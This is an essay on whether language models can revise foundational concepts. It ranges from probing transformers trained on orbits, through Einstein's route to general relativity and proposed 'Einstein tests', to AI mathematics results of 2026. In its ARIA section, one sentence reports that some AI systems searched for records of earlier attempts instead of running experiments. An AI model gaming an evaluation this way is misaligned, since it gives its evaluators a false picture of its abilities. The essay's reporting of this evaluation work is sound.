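Liu and colleagues first found a fault in how the original transformer received its coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and, as is usual for transformers, represented each bin by a list of numbers that was random at the start of training. Neighbouring bins therefore started out no more alike than distant ones, and the transformer had to learn from the data which bins were close together, which it did only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to read each bin's coordinate from its list of numbers, they got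 an R² of 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, the transformer could not calculate distances reliably, let alone a force that depends on 1/r².

Liu and colleagues instead entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby positions had similar inputs from the start. Vafa and colleagues had also tried this and found that it worked less well. This seems to be because small errors feed into later predictions and grow until the predicted planet falls into the Sun or flies off. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the positions during training, which trained the network to predict well despite its own errors. With the right amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

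The remaining assumption was how far back the network could look. Liu and colleagues searched its internal numbers for forces and for the measurements of an ellipse, using linear probes like those McGrath and colleagues used on AlphaZero. Changing the length of the history reversed the result:

| Positions the network could use | R² for forces | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Last 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
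| Last 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

A little algebra explains why two positions favour forces. If Δt is the short time between observations and a is the planet's acceleration, then

r_next ≈ 2r_now − r_before + a(Δt)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed. The network only has to learn the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that can use 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

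The longer history also gave more accurate long-range forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Better prediction therefore does not automatically lead to deeper concepts. In this experiment, a designer who cared only about accuracy would choose the network with Kepler's ellipses, even though Newton's concepts are deeper.

But Liu and colleagues also made the problem easier. Their simulated star has the same mass in every orbit, so a planet's acceleration depends only on its position. In the original data, the heaviest stars could be ten times as massive as the lightest, and the transformer had to infer the mass from the planets' motion. Two positions are not enough for that, because a planet with a given position and velocity follows a more sharply curved path around a heavier star. Limiting the history to two positions works here partly because the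 transformer no longer has to infer the star's mass.

Liu and colleagues did not retrain their network on a new task, so it is unclear whether it would pass the test that the original transformer failed. Their probes, like those used on AlphaZero, do not show that the network uses the force to make its predictions. They speculate that a network with Newton's forces would cope better with situations unlike its training data.

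Their results weaken one interpretation of the original failure. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) cites it as evidence that systems which generalize from data risk learning shortcuts instead of causal laws. That risk is real, but some of the failure seems to have come from how this transformer received its coordinates.

### What the designers supplied

In each of the experiments that found a familiar concept, the researchers had already done part of the work:

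| Study | Supplied by the researchers | Learned by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Iten and colleagues | two internal numbers, steady change and circular orbits | how to convert directions seen from Earth into steadily growing angles |
| Chen and colleagues | the rule that variables come in pairs | an approximate number of variables and one possible set of them |
| Liu and colleagues | the Sun at the origin, a fixed stellar mass and a two-position history | how acceleration depends on position |

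The results still have value despite this help. Vafa and colleagues cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which is roughly that no learning method beats another on average if every possible pattern is equally likely. Any learner that does well with limited data, whether a person or a network, must therefore favour some patterns over others.

The more important questions are how specific the assumptions are and whether someone could have chosen them without knowing the answer. The assumption that nearby positions should have similar descriptions is useful in most of physics. Using two positions is a more specific assumption, and Liu and colleagues made it because they knew the form of Newton's equations. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that recovered the law of gravitation, but its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion.

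A false built-in assumption can also be hard to detect. Mars moves in an ellipse and speeds up as it approaches the Sun, so its angle as seen from the Sun does not grow steadily. SciNet could still keep its rule by storing an imaginary angle that does grow steadily, which the decoder could learn to correct. The predictions would still be good, so they would not reveal that the assumption of steady motion was false.

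Some systems have no quantities that change so simply. For these, Iten and colleagues suggest ranking the possible rules by complexity and trying more complex ones until the predictions are accurate enough. Such a program would at least change one of its basic assumptions when its predictions failed, although people would still have to decide which rules it could try and how to rank them.

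## Whether a language model could have found general relativity

People who doubt whether a language model could revise a foundational concept often choose general relativity as their example, because Albert Einstein had so little data to guide him. In 1907, Newton's theory of gravity matched almost everything astronomers could measure, so a program that changes its assumptions only when its predictions fail would have found little to change. Within eight years, Einstein had replaced the theory's central concept. Newton described gravity as a force that pulls bodies through a space and time that matter does not affect. In Einstein's general theory of relativity, matter curves space and time, and a falling body follows the straightest path through them.

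### What Einstein changed and what he knew

Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity had already abandoned absolute time, but it covered only observers moving at a constant velocity and left out gravity. Newton's law of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r², no longer made sense as it stood, because it depends on the distance r between two bodies at the same moment. Under special relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which events happen at the same moment.

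Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, draws on the historian of science John Norton to recount Einstein's path to general relativity. In 1907, while writing a review of special relativity, Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity, which he later called his happiest thought. In a related thought experiment, a physicist stands in a closed lift that accelerates upwards through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor accelerates towards them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate, whatever they are made of.

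Objects on Earth also fall at the same rate, but in Newton's theory this is a coincidence. A body's inertial mass, mᵢ, measures how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass, m_g, measures how strongly gravity pulls it. Since force is mass times acceleration, mᵢa = m_g g, so a = (m_g/mᵢ)g. All bodies fall at the same rate only if the two masses are always equal. Newton confirmed that they are equal to about one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later confirmed it to about one in a billion. Einstein explained this with the equivalence principle, according to which standing in a gravitational field and accelerating through empty space are physically the same situation.

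The principle has consequences that nobody had observed. Light takes a hundred-millionth of a second to cross a lift 3 metres wide. In that time, a lift that starts from rest and accelerates upwards at 9.8 m/s² rises by ½gt², or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres. To someone inside, the ray bends downwards by that distance, which is less than a third of the width of a proton. If an accelerating lift is equivalent to a lift at rest in a gravitational field, gravity must bend light too. A similar calculation shows that a clock gains about one second in 30 million years on another clock 10 metres below it.

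In 1912 Einstein turned to the mathematics of curved spaces, with help from his friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. In the theory they were working towards, free fall is unforced motion. A falling apple follows the straightest path through curved spacetime (space and time taken together), while the ground pushes a person standing on it away from such a path. In Thagard's terms, the concept of falling jumped branches, from forced to unforced motion.

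Grossmann found the right measure of curvature, but the two men rejected the equations it led to, because they wrongly believed that these did not reduce to Newton's law in weak, unchanging fields. In 1913 they published ten complicated equations that Einstein had built from physical clues instead. By the summer of 1915 he knew that these gave the wrong orbit for Mercury and could not account for rotation. He went back to an earlier idea, that the equations should hold in every system of coordinates, and presented the final version on 25 November:

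R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κT_ik

The left side describes the curvature of spacetime, and the right side describes the matter and energy in it, multiplied by a constant.

Mercury's orbit was the best-known fault in Newton's predictions. The point where the planet comes closest to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than the theory implied, and an arcsecond is only 1/3,600 of a degree. Mercury circles the Sun about 415 times in a century, so the error is less than one part in ten million of the angle it travels. Einstein's equations give an extra shift per orbit of

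6πGM / (a(1 − e²)c²),

where M is the Sun's mass, a is half the length of the orbit and e measures how stretched it is. This comes to about 0.10 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 a century, with no number adjusted to fit.

Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) calls this result a postdiction, because astronomers had known about the discrepancy for decades. The theory also predicted that starlight passing near the Sun bends twice as much as a Newtonian estimate implies. Astronomers tested this prediction during the eclipse of 1919, four years after Einstein finished the theory.

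### The argument that language models cannot jump

Zahavy uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's classification of reasoning. Deduction means applying a rule to a case to get a result, and induction means drawing a rule from many cases and their results. Abduction means proposing an explanation for a surprising result. Astronomers reasoned by abduction when they suggested that an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan, was disturbing Mercury's orbit.

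His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Newtonian gravity left almost no error, so a system that learns by reducing its errors would have had no reason to replace it.
2. Deduction cannot supply new axioms, because it has to start from axioms.
3. Finding the axioms of general relativity therefore took a leap of abduction.
4. Einstein made this leap by imagining physical experiences, such as falling or standing in the lift.
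5. Language models have words but no such experience to draw on, so they cannot make the leap.

In his paper, Zahavy distinguishes two kinds of abduction, according to The Decoder's article *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. In ordinary abduction, someone picks the most plausible of the known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. Zahavy concedes that language models can do this. Vulcan was an explanation of this kind, since astronomers already had the concept of a planet. "Manipulative abduction" means inventing a cause that nobody has yet put into words, by acting on a physical or imagined model and seeing what happens.

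Zahavy also concedes that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915, but he claims that it could not have come up with those assumptions.

### Signals other than prediction error

The first premise is right about Newton's predictions, but a theory can predict well and still be flawed, because two theories can each fit their own data and contradict each other. Zahavy himself thinks that an AI built to search the scientific literature for inconsistencies might detect that the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism is incompatible with absolute time, much as it might find a bug in code. By 1907 the conflict between special relativity and Newton's law of gravity was just as visible.

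He replies that finding an error is different from fixing it, and the history supports him. Physicists could see from the conflict between Newtonian gravity and special relativity that they needed a new theory of gravity, but not which one. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström also set out to reconcile gravity with special relativity, and by 1913 he had a consistent theory. It implied that the Sun does not bend starlight, but observations during the 1919 eclipse showed that it does.

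The equality of inertial and gravitational mass was a better clue. A program trained only to reduce its errors would not have used it, because Newton's theory predicts falling bodies perfectly once someone sets mᵢ equal to m_g. A program that scores theories by description length might have used it, because Newton's theory needs an extra statement that the two masses are equal in every substance, and a theory with only one kind of mass does not.

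Zahavy answers a similar objection by saying that simplicity often becomes visible only afterwards. Einstein worked through tensors he later abandoned and equations much longer than Newton's. A program that accepted only changes that shortened its theory would have stopped at the first of these. It would probably have preferred adding the planet Vulcan, which requires only a few numbers for its mass and orbit.

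Physicists made a similar repair to the concept of the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light waves. An experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley in 1887 failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, Hendrik Lorentz saved the concept with a small added assumption, that objects shorten in the direction they move through the ether by just enough to cancel the expected signal.

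Zahavy's first premise therefore counts strongly against a program that must improve its score at every step, but less against one that can develop several theories for a long time, including ugly ones, and compare them later. Einstein also had some error signal by 1915. Mercury's orbit was evidence against his 1913 equations and for the ones that replaced them, although it did not give him the idea of curved spacetime.

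### Where the axioms came from

A system can guess at axioms, deduce their consequences and discard the guesses that lead to problems, even though nobody can deduce an axiom from nothing. Zahavy lists seven principles that Einstein wanted his theory to satisfy, including the equivalence principle and agreement with Newton's law in weak fields. He suggests that current systems could in principle find mistaken constraints, such as Einstein's assumption about unchanging fields, by testing subsets of the axioms. Seven principles have only 2⁷ = 128 subsets, so a machine could try them all, whereas that one mistake delayed Einstein and Grossmann by more than two years. But someone must first write down the seven principles, and Zahavy thinks this step requires a leap.

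Einstein's history makes it doubtful that imagined experience supplied all of them. He reasoned from physical situations and requirements, such as falling bodies and the conservation of energy, but he also looked for equations that keep the same form in every coordinate system. Physical reasoning led him to the equivalence principle, but also to the failed equations of 1913. The mathematics of curvature led him to the final equations, once he trusted it. That mathematics was already in print, so a model trained on text could have learned it. Zahavy could fairly reply that without the equivalence principle, nobody would have looked to that mathematics for a theory of gravity.

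Discovering the equivalence principle may not have required a body. Inside a lift that accelerates upwards at g, a released object accelerates towards the floor at g, whatever its mass. In a gravitational field it accelerates at (m_g/mᵢ)g, which equals g when its gravitational mass m_g and inertial mass mᵢ are equal. A system that handles only symbols can work out that the two results match. Any competent nineteenth-century physicist could have done the same, and all of them knew what falling feels like, but Einstein's new step was to treat the match as an identity instead of a coincidence. Zahavy quotes Einstein as saying that words seemed to play no part in his thinking, but this is one person's account of how his thinking felt, and it does not show that the same idea could not be reached another way.

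Near the end of his paper, Zahavy suggests that a machine might also need strong beliefs about how the world should be, and mentions Kepler's Neoplatonic belief that the Sun belongs at the centre. The writer Ian Leslie develops this idea, describing such convictions as search heuristics that push scientists towards explanations they could not have spotted in the data. Michael Faraday's discovery of the electromagnetic field came partly from his Christian belief that an orderly creation should have an underlying unity, and Einstein was similarly convinced that the universe is a unified whole.

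If Leslie is right, a machine needs a reason to pursue an idea that the data do not yet support, and this seems easier to supply than a body. Someone could instruct a language model to treat every exact coincidence as a clue. But many coincidences, such as the Sun and the Moon looking almost the same size from Earth, have no deep law behind them. A system with Einstein's convictions would therefore also need some of his judgement about when to apply them.

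The last premise has become harder to defend as stated, because many systems built on language models can write and run programs. Such a system can simulate a lift and drop things in it. But a simulation contains only the physics someone has put into it. If the code uses Newton's laws with equal inertial and gravitational mass, objects in the lift will fall as they do on Earth, but the simulation will not show gravity bending light unless someone has already added that.

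Zahavy hopes for help from world models, neural networks that learn to simulate an environment. He prefers ones that let a user act inside the simulation, such as DeepMind's Genie, because a system could then cut the lift's cable instead of watching a video of a lift. This would allow more experiments, but a network trained on everyday scenes would learn everyday physics, in which light appears to travel in straight lines. A better simulator would also mainly help with imagining an observation, and Zahavy says that someone must then find the best explanation for it. His argument gives good reason to doubt that training on prediction alone would have produced general relativity, but it does not show that language models are "structurally incapable" of it.

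### Training a model on the past

Demis Hassabis proposed a test at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train a model on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. The El País column *El test de Einstein* (2026) reports that Hassabis expects an AI system to pass within the next decade. The test requires a historical cutoff model, a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date.

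The choice of cutoff date greatly affects how much a model would have to discover. Einstein published the equivalence principle in his 1907 review and a paper on how gravity bends light in 1911, so the training data of a model with a cutoff at the end of 1911 could include both. The model would still have to connect gravity with curved spacetime, which is itself a conceptual revision, but it would not have to make the leap that Zahavy considers the main obstacle. With a cutoff at the end of 1906, the training data would include special relativity, but the model would have to take both steps.

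David Benrimoh, David Harel and colleagues published a more detailed procedure, the Einstein Test, in May 2026. Developers first submit their system and describe how they train it. A committee then chooses a past breakthrough and collects what people knew before it, and the testers describe the problems that scientists faced at the time. The system can ask for experiments, and the testers supply the results of any that were possible in that period. The system passes if it reaches a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one.

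Formal equivalence is a weak standard because, as with Einstein's rule for adding speeds, a system could reach the right formula without revising a concept. In special relativity, an observer moving at speed v assigns an event the time

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²),

where t and x are the time and place that an observer at rest assigns to it. According to Zahavy, Henri Poincaré and others had treated t′ as a fictitious time, while Einstein took it to be time in the ordinary sense. A system that wrote down this formula and called t′ a calculating device could pass the test and still believe in absolute time. Examiners could find out by asking which of two moving clocks shows the true time. A system that had revised the concept should answer that neither does.

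The independent researcher Michael Hla has made the most direct attempt so far. His model, Machina Mirabilis, has 3.3 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. He trained it on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900 to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. The fullest account of the results is *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on an article in *Nature*.

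Hla gave the model descriptions of phenomena that physicists could already observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also gave it the lift thought experiment. In response to the photoelectric effect, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. It did not develop the suggestion, and most of its answers failed. According to 张, the model could write plausible language about physics but mostly imitated old texts without understanding how the phenomena were related.

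Even the good answer is hard to interpret. Books from before 1900 discuss Newton's theory that light consists of particles, so the model may have been repeating an old idea instead of reaching a new one. Hla's model also received a large hint, because its question included the lift thought experiment. Einstein had to realize himself that a physicist in a lift had something to do with gravity.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger historical model, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931. By a common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, training Talkie took more than 40 times as much computation as training Machina Mirabilis. Talkie is unsuitable for Hassabis's test because physicists had been discussing general relativity for 15 years by 1931. Levine and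 colleagues suggest testing historical models on later ideas, such as those in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

Researchers tested models trained on pre-1931 text on a task related to Turing's work. They gave the models a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved only those that needed one simple line, such as adding two numbers, or a small change to one of the examples. One model, Talkie, was given a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests some grasp of inverse operations, but it is far from inventing the computer.

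Talkie also shows how hard it is to keep later knowledge out of the training data. A scanned book may carry the wrong date, or a modern editor may have added an introduction or footnotes. The researchers built a filter to remove documents with anachronisms, but an early version of the model still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws. The larger version learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. In a test on general relativity, a single footnote about curved spacetime could give away the answer.

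Teaching such a model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues began with old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but they later used one modern language model to grade Talkie's answers and another to converse with it. After this training, an earlier version of Talkie wrote in the style of an internet list. A modern grader that knows physics might similarly reward answers that sound modern.

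Old text is also poor training material. When Levine and colleagues trained models on scanned pages transcribed by conventional software, the models learned only 30% as efficiently as they did from human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI transcription makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts. A mostly English collection would also be a handicap in a test on relativity, because Einstein and many of the physicists he argued with published in German.

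For these reasons, the failure of a small historical model is very weak evidence about whether language models can revise concepts. A fair test would first check whether the model can solve problems from an 1899 physics textbook. If it can't, that is enough to explain why it didn't find relativity, since a student who couldn't solve those problems wouldn't find it either.

Larger models will help, but perhaps not enough. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough, they think, to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which was much worse at physics than the best models of 2026. The models that might now be strong enough to find general relativity have already been trained on text about it, and any model without that training is probably still too weak.

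### Disguised discoveries and invented worlds

One way around this problem is to use a modern model and disguise the question. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite important discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms of their fields and ask language models to solve them. This makes it harder for a model to recite an answer, but the model might still recognize a familiar discovery from its structure. A puzzle about a person in a sealed box who cannot tell whether she is falling would remind many readers of Einstein. The puzzle's writer has also already decided which facts matter.

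Researchers can avoid the problem of memory more completely by inventing a world whose laws nobody has written about. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, describes doing this with a system called Albert. The agency created five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden rules that do not hold on Earth. Albert uses a language model in several roles. One proposes hypotheses and experiments, another chooses which to test, and a third runs the experiment with three to six simulated instruments. Albert repeats this cycle for up to 24 hours, until it submits a theory.

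| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relationships | all rules but one | all rules |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology | at most 3 of 5 | at most 3 of 5 |
| Genetics | at most 3 of 5 | at most 3 of 5 |
| Physics | at most 3 of 5 | at most 3 of 5 |

The chemistry result is impressive because GPT-5.5 could not have looked up rules that existed only in ARIA's simulator. It counts against the claim that language models can only repeat laws they have already seen or derive simple consequences from them. ARIA also found that GPT-5.5 did much better than models released about six months earlier.

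The scoring was generous, though. Each model had three attempts at each world, and only the best one counted. A system with a one-in-three chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in three attempts about 70% of the time. ARIA did not subtract points for false rules, so a system could also improve its score by submitting many guesses. Language models did the marking, although people checked many of the results. In early runs, some systems looked for records of previous attempts instead of doing experiments, so ARIA had to isolate the runs.

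ARIA keeps the details of the worlds secret so that they do not end up in training data, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether any of the rules called for a new concept. Even a very strange rule, such as sugar dissolving faster in cold water than in hot, can still be a new law in familiar terms. ARIA's designers also chose the instruments, and so decided which quantities the system could measure. They say they aren't sure whether the common criticism that models cannot invent new categories is correct, and they have asked for ideas for experiments that could settle it.

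One such experiment could use a world with a "warmth meter" whose reading depends on temperature in some situations and on the total amount of heat in others, so that no simple law about warmth holds everywhere. A system could add an exception for each failure, or it could conclude that "warmth" combines two quantities and replace it with both. The second response would be a conceptual revision, which the system could demonstrate by correctly predicting the results of new experiments that the patched theory gets wrong. Because the training data of modern models already covers heat and temperature, a real test would need two quantities with no real-world counterpart.

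### What a pass or a failure would mean

Nearly everyone would fail the Einstein test. The column in El País asks what a machine passing it would imply about the rest of humanity. According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek news page, Elon Musk objected that such a feat goes far beyond general human intelligence, so the test would define superintelligence. This is a good objection to using the test as a threshold for human-level AI. It matters less for whether AI systems can revise foundational concepts, because that doesn't depend on what an average person can do.

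The rarity of the achievement affects how to interpret a model's failure. Many able physicists had the same evidence as Einstein and did not find his theory. Suppose a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it on each attempt. The chance that a hundred independent attempts would all fail is then about 90%, even though a company that could afford a few thousand attempts would probably get the theory. To learn from failures, testers therefore need to run the test many times or give credit for partial steps.

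Examiners can also give away too much when they choose the question. In 1911 many leading physicists were more concerned with radiation and the new idea of quanta than with gravity, so an examiner who asks a system to improve the theory of gravity has already told it where to look. One who draws attention to falling bodies has told it even more. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues warn that the initial guidance must not highlight facts whose importance became clear only later.

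Choosing the question is a large part of research. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, describes going from a top student to what he considers a mediocre researcher. At school he could predict what the examiners wanted, but in research he found it hard to question what he had learned. An Einstein test that supplies a well-chosen question is more like an exam, because the model doesn't have to choose the question itself.

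Testers could give the system less help by supplying the whole literature of the period and asking which parts of physics need new concepts. They could also check how it treats problems that turned out not to need new concepts. In 1911, irregularities in the motions of both Mercury and the Moon puzzled astronomers. The Moon's later proved to come mostly from small changes in the Earth's rotation. A system that proposed a new theory of space and time to explain them would be too quick to revise basic concepts.

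A single success would be strong evidence that a system can revise its foundational concepts, provided the testers could rule out leaked text and excessive hints. Einstein's equations are too specific for a system to find by accident and also justify well. A system that failed might still be able to revise concepts elsewhere, because general relativity is an unusually hard case that required a lot of reasoning from little data. Kepler, who arguably replaced the ancient concept of an orbit, had years of detailed observations of Mars to work from, and a machine might do better with a problem like his.

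## Whether the discoveries of 2026 changed any basic concepts

In 2026 AI systems solved problems that mathematicians and physicists had failed to solve for decades, so the evidence now includes real research as well as reconstructions of past discoveries. But nearly all of these problems were stated in established concepts, and a system can solve such a problem brilliantly without changing any of those concepts.

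In July, Shalyt and colleagues sorted the discoveries of physics into three classes and looked for AI results in each:

- *New solutions or capabilities*, such as the transistor. AI examples include programs that predict the weather or the shapes of proteins.
- *New equations or laws*, such as Kepler's laws. One AI example is a formula for the concentration of dark matter.
- *New frameworks*, such as calculus or general relativity, which bring in a new principle or a new mathematical language. Shalyt and colleagues found no AI example.

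These classes differ from the four degrees of change. A new framework need not replace existing concepts. Calculus gave physicists a new language, but they kept their concepts of distance and time. Kepler's laws fall in the second class, although according to Barker they included a new concept of an orbit. Shalyt and colleagues also warn that the classes overlap. Karl Schwarzschild's formula for the spacetime around a single star is technically a new solution of Einstein's equations, but it led physicists to the idea of black holes.

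Shalyt and colleagues attribute the empty third class to the difficulty of judging in advance which ideas are worth pursuing, rather than to a lack of creativity. They write that a system can easily produce new ideas if it can search a large enough space. If a system proposed a million principles, only one of them good, and a filter kept the good one and rejected 99% of the rest, about 10,000 bad ideas would remain. Testing them all, at one day of computing each, would take 27 years. The best physicists choose much better than this, but they rarely write down how they do it, so models have little to learn from. Shalyt and colleagues also blame training that rewards agreement with a field's consensus.

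A single AI result in the third class would end this record but might not refute the explanation. The result would support Shalyt and colleagues if it came from a system trained to judge and pursue unusual ideas, as they recommend, and would count against them if it came from a model with ordinary training. It would also count against them if AI systems could find new principles in invented worlds and in historical tests like Hassabis's but not in current physics, because the obstacle might then be that the remaining theories are too complex or too hard to test.

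### Three questions that people had set

In January 2026 the physicist Andrew Strominger brought OpenAI a problem that he and his collaborators had failed to solve. The problem concerned scattering amplitudes, the complex numbers physicists use to calculate the probability of each outcome of a particle collision. Gluons, which carry the strong nuclear force, can spin in either of two directions relative to their motion, labelled plus and minus. Physicists had usually assumed that when exactly one gluon is minus, the amplitude is zero in the simplest approximation.

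It turned out that the amplitude can be nonzero for special arrangements of the gluons' momenta. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that Strominger chose a problem that physicists understood well enough to pose clearly. GPT-5.2 Pro, a commercially available model, proposed an answer, and an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. Strominger and three other physicists then spent a week analyzing the solution and checking it by hand. One of them, Alex Lupsasca, who works at OpenAI, called the result the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI.

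The discovery corrected a common belief about a quantity physicists had already defined, so it added a law. In March, the same team published a similar result for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. That shows the discovery was fruitful, but neither result changed the meaning of "amplitude" or "gluon."

OpenAI's next well-known result answered a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946: among n points in a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? In a square grid with a spacing of 1, each interior point has four neighbours at that distance. If the spacing is 1/5, it has 12, because a point 3 squares away along one axis and 4 along the other is as far away as a point 5 squares along a single axis. Each pair involves two points, so a large grid has about 6n pairs instead of 2n. Finer grids do better, but the gain is slow. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better,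 meaning that for any ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

An internal OpenAI model disproved this, which means that for some fixed δ > 0 there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1+δ) pairs. According to Shalyt and colleagues, the model combined techniques from two fields of mathematics. This connection, which mathematicians had missed, could prove more useful than the answer. But the question and all the concepts in it came from Erdős, and connecting two sets of concepts doesn't change either set.

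The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns maps defined by polynomials, such as F(x, y) = (x + y², y). If the output of this map is (u, v), then y = v and x = u − v², so another polynomial map undoes it. Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much a map magnifies small areas or volumes, is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever this determinant is a nonzero constant, a polynomial map undoes the original one. Anthropic's model Claude Fable found a counterexample, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced in July.

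People can check a counterexample like this without understanding where it came from. They calculate the determinant and then look for two different inputs that give the same output, because a map with such a pair has no inverse. Claude's construction was hard to understand at first, though mathematicians later explained it geometrically. Again, the question used only old concepts, and the answer was an object that those concepts already described.

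For mathematics, a better test of conceptual change is whether a result introduces a definition that other people go on to use. Nearly every mathematical concept is derived in the strict sense, because it can be defined in terms of sets. But mathematicians in whole fields use some definitions to frame their questions. One example is the definition of a group, which captures what all kinds of symmetry have in common. None of the three results is known for such a definition, although explanations of them may yet produce one.

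### Results too large to read

In September OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. On 20 November, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution. If correct, it settles the problem even if OpenAI's proof contains a mistake. Neither answer would change what physicists mean by velocity, pressure or viscosity, because the problem takes the equations as given.

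In October, OpenAI followed its claim with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a release of 722 manuscripts from the same unpublished model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, but OpenAI acknowledged that the others could contain errors. The mathematician Peter Woit called the release a "math dump" in *AI and Chiral Fermions* (2026). Later that month, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) singled out one AI proof because human experts had worked through it, unlike other recent AI proofs. Mathematicians can't adopt a definition they haven't read, so it is too early to conclude that the 722 manuscripts contain no important new concepts.

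A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be more likely to change a basic concept. The hypothesis states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the Riemann zeta function equals zero only at complex numbers with real part 1/2. If true, it would tell mathematicians a great deal about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reports that in March the mathematician Terence Tao said he was fairly sure a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas.

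Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November. He says that he steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take more than a year and a half. The groups that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

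The code's only direct dependency is Mathlib, so any new term in it must ultimately be defined in Mathlib's terms, and any new concept is therefore derived in the strict sense. But Mathlib also defines a group in older terms, so a derived concept could still change how mathematicians think about primes. If Tao was right, the proof contains either such a concept or a new connection, and nobody yet knows which. Alessandro Maria Masullo's 900-page draft, which he wrote without AI and which mathematicians are still checking, may help. If both proofs are correct, a concept central to both would be a good candidate for one that the problem requires.

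All of these results add laws, in the sense that they establish new facts in an existing vocabulary. They differ more in how far people have checked and absorbed them:

| Result | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gluon amplitudes | derived again by hand, and extended to gravitons |
| Unit-distance conjecture | mathematicians have published remarks on the disproof |
| Jacobian conjecture | explained and generalized |
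| Navier–Stokes | a stronger solution announced in November |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | many checked in Lean, others possibly wrong |
| Riemann hypothesis | certified in Lean, but nobody fully understands the proof |

The Clay institute had not decided whether to award its prize for the Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

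### New work on old physics

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, reportedly solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems in one test. Because the problems were unpublished, the model could not recite the answers, but the people who wrote them knew the answers and stated the questions in the accepted terms of physics. The test therefore measures mastery of current concepts, and a model that rejected a question because one of its concepts was faulty would lose the mark.

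Research gives a model more freedom, though sometimes only a little. The particle physicist Nathaniel Craig used Astra to work on a fifty-year-old problem with the weak nuclear force. Physicists can calculate the strong force by replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points, but the weak force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, which is hard to reproduce consistently on a grid. Martin Lüscher solved a simple version of the problem in 1998. Craig proposed a strategy for extending the solution to more complicated forces and refined it over several rounds with Astra and outside experts. The resulting proof was largely Astra's, but the grid and Lüscher's approach to it both came from people.

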